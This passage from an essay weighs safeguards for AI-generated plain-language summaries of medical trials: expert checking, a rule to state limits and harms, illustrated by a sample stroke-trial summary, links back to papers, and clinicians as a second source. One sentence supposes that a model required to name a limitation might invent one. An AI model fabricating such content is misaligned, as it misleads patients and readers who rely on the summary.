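One compromise is to let a summary stand alone once an expert has checked it against the paper, so that each reader doesn't have to. The trial by Devane and colleagues supports this. After people had corrected the errors in ChatGPT-assisted summaries, readers understood them as well as Cochrane's own. The publishing staff whom Nunn and Pinfield interviewed thought that large journals couldn't afford editor-written summaries for every article. Generated drafts lower that cost, but the compromise only works if editors still have each one checked.

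A publisher could also require every summary to include the limits of the finding and any harms. For the stroke trial, a version that meets this rule might read:

> Researchers gave 2,000 people aged 50 to 70 with high blood pressure and no earlier stroke either a new pill or a dummy pill for two years. Out of every 100 people, 1 had a stroke on the new pill and 2 on the dummy pill. But 3 in 100 fainted on the new pill and 1 in 100 on the dummy pill. So few people had strokes that the difference could be due to chance. One participant in ten stopped coming to check-ups, so the researchers may have missed some strokes.

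This takes less than a minute to read, and a patient could take it to a doctor without having seen the paper. The rule deals with omissions, the most common problem, but it doesn't guarantee that the required sentences are true. A model that has to name a limitation might invent one if the abstract mentions none.

Even a good summary can lose its context when people copy or share it. BioPharma-Reporter's *Telling it how it is* (2021) quotes advice from Open Pharma that summaries should put findings in a wider context and link back to the paper. A link takes almost no effort to add and helps the few readers who want more.

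### A clinician as the second source

KFF found that 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other health professional, who could serve as a second source. Some would have gone anyway, since 41% of AI health users said a major reason they used it was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. KFF also didn't ask whether they mentioned what the AI had told them.

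A doctor who knows that a patient has fainted before can explain why the new pill might be a bad choice for them, which the paper can't do. A cancer specialist would probably recognize the advice about fatty food as wrong without looking anything up. But the doctor may not have read the trial. If the patient brings the title or a link as well as the summary, the doctor can check what the researchers found.

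This safeguard is weakest for some of the people who rely on AI most. Among adults under 30, 36% had used AI for physical health and 21% had done so without following up with a professional, which is more than half of the users. Nearly four in ten AI health users under 30 said a major reason for using AI was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Doctors also differ in how they respond to patients who bring research. One patient in Nunn and Pinfield's interviews had met a pain specialist who dismissed it and a family doctor who was always happy to discuss it.
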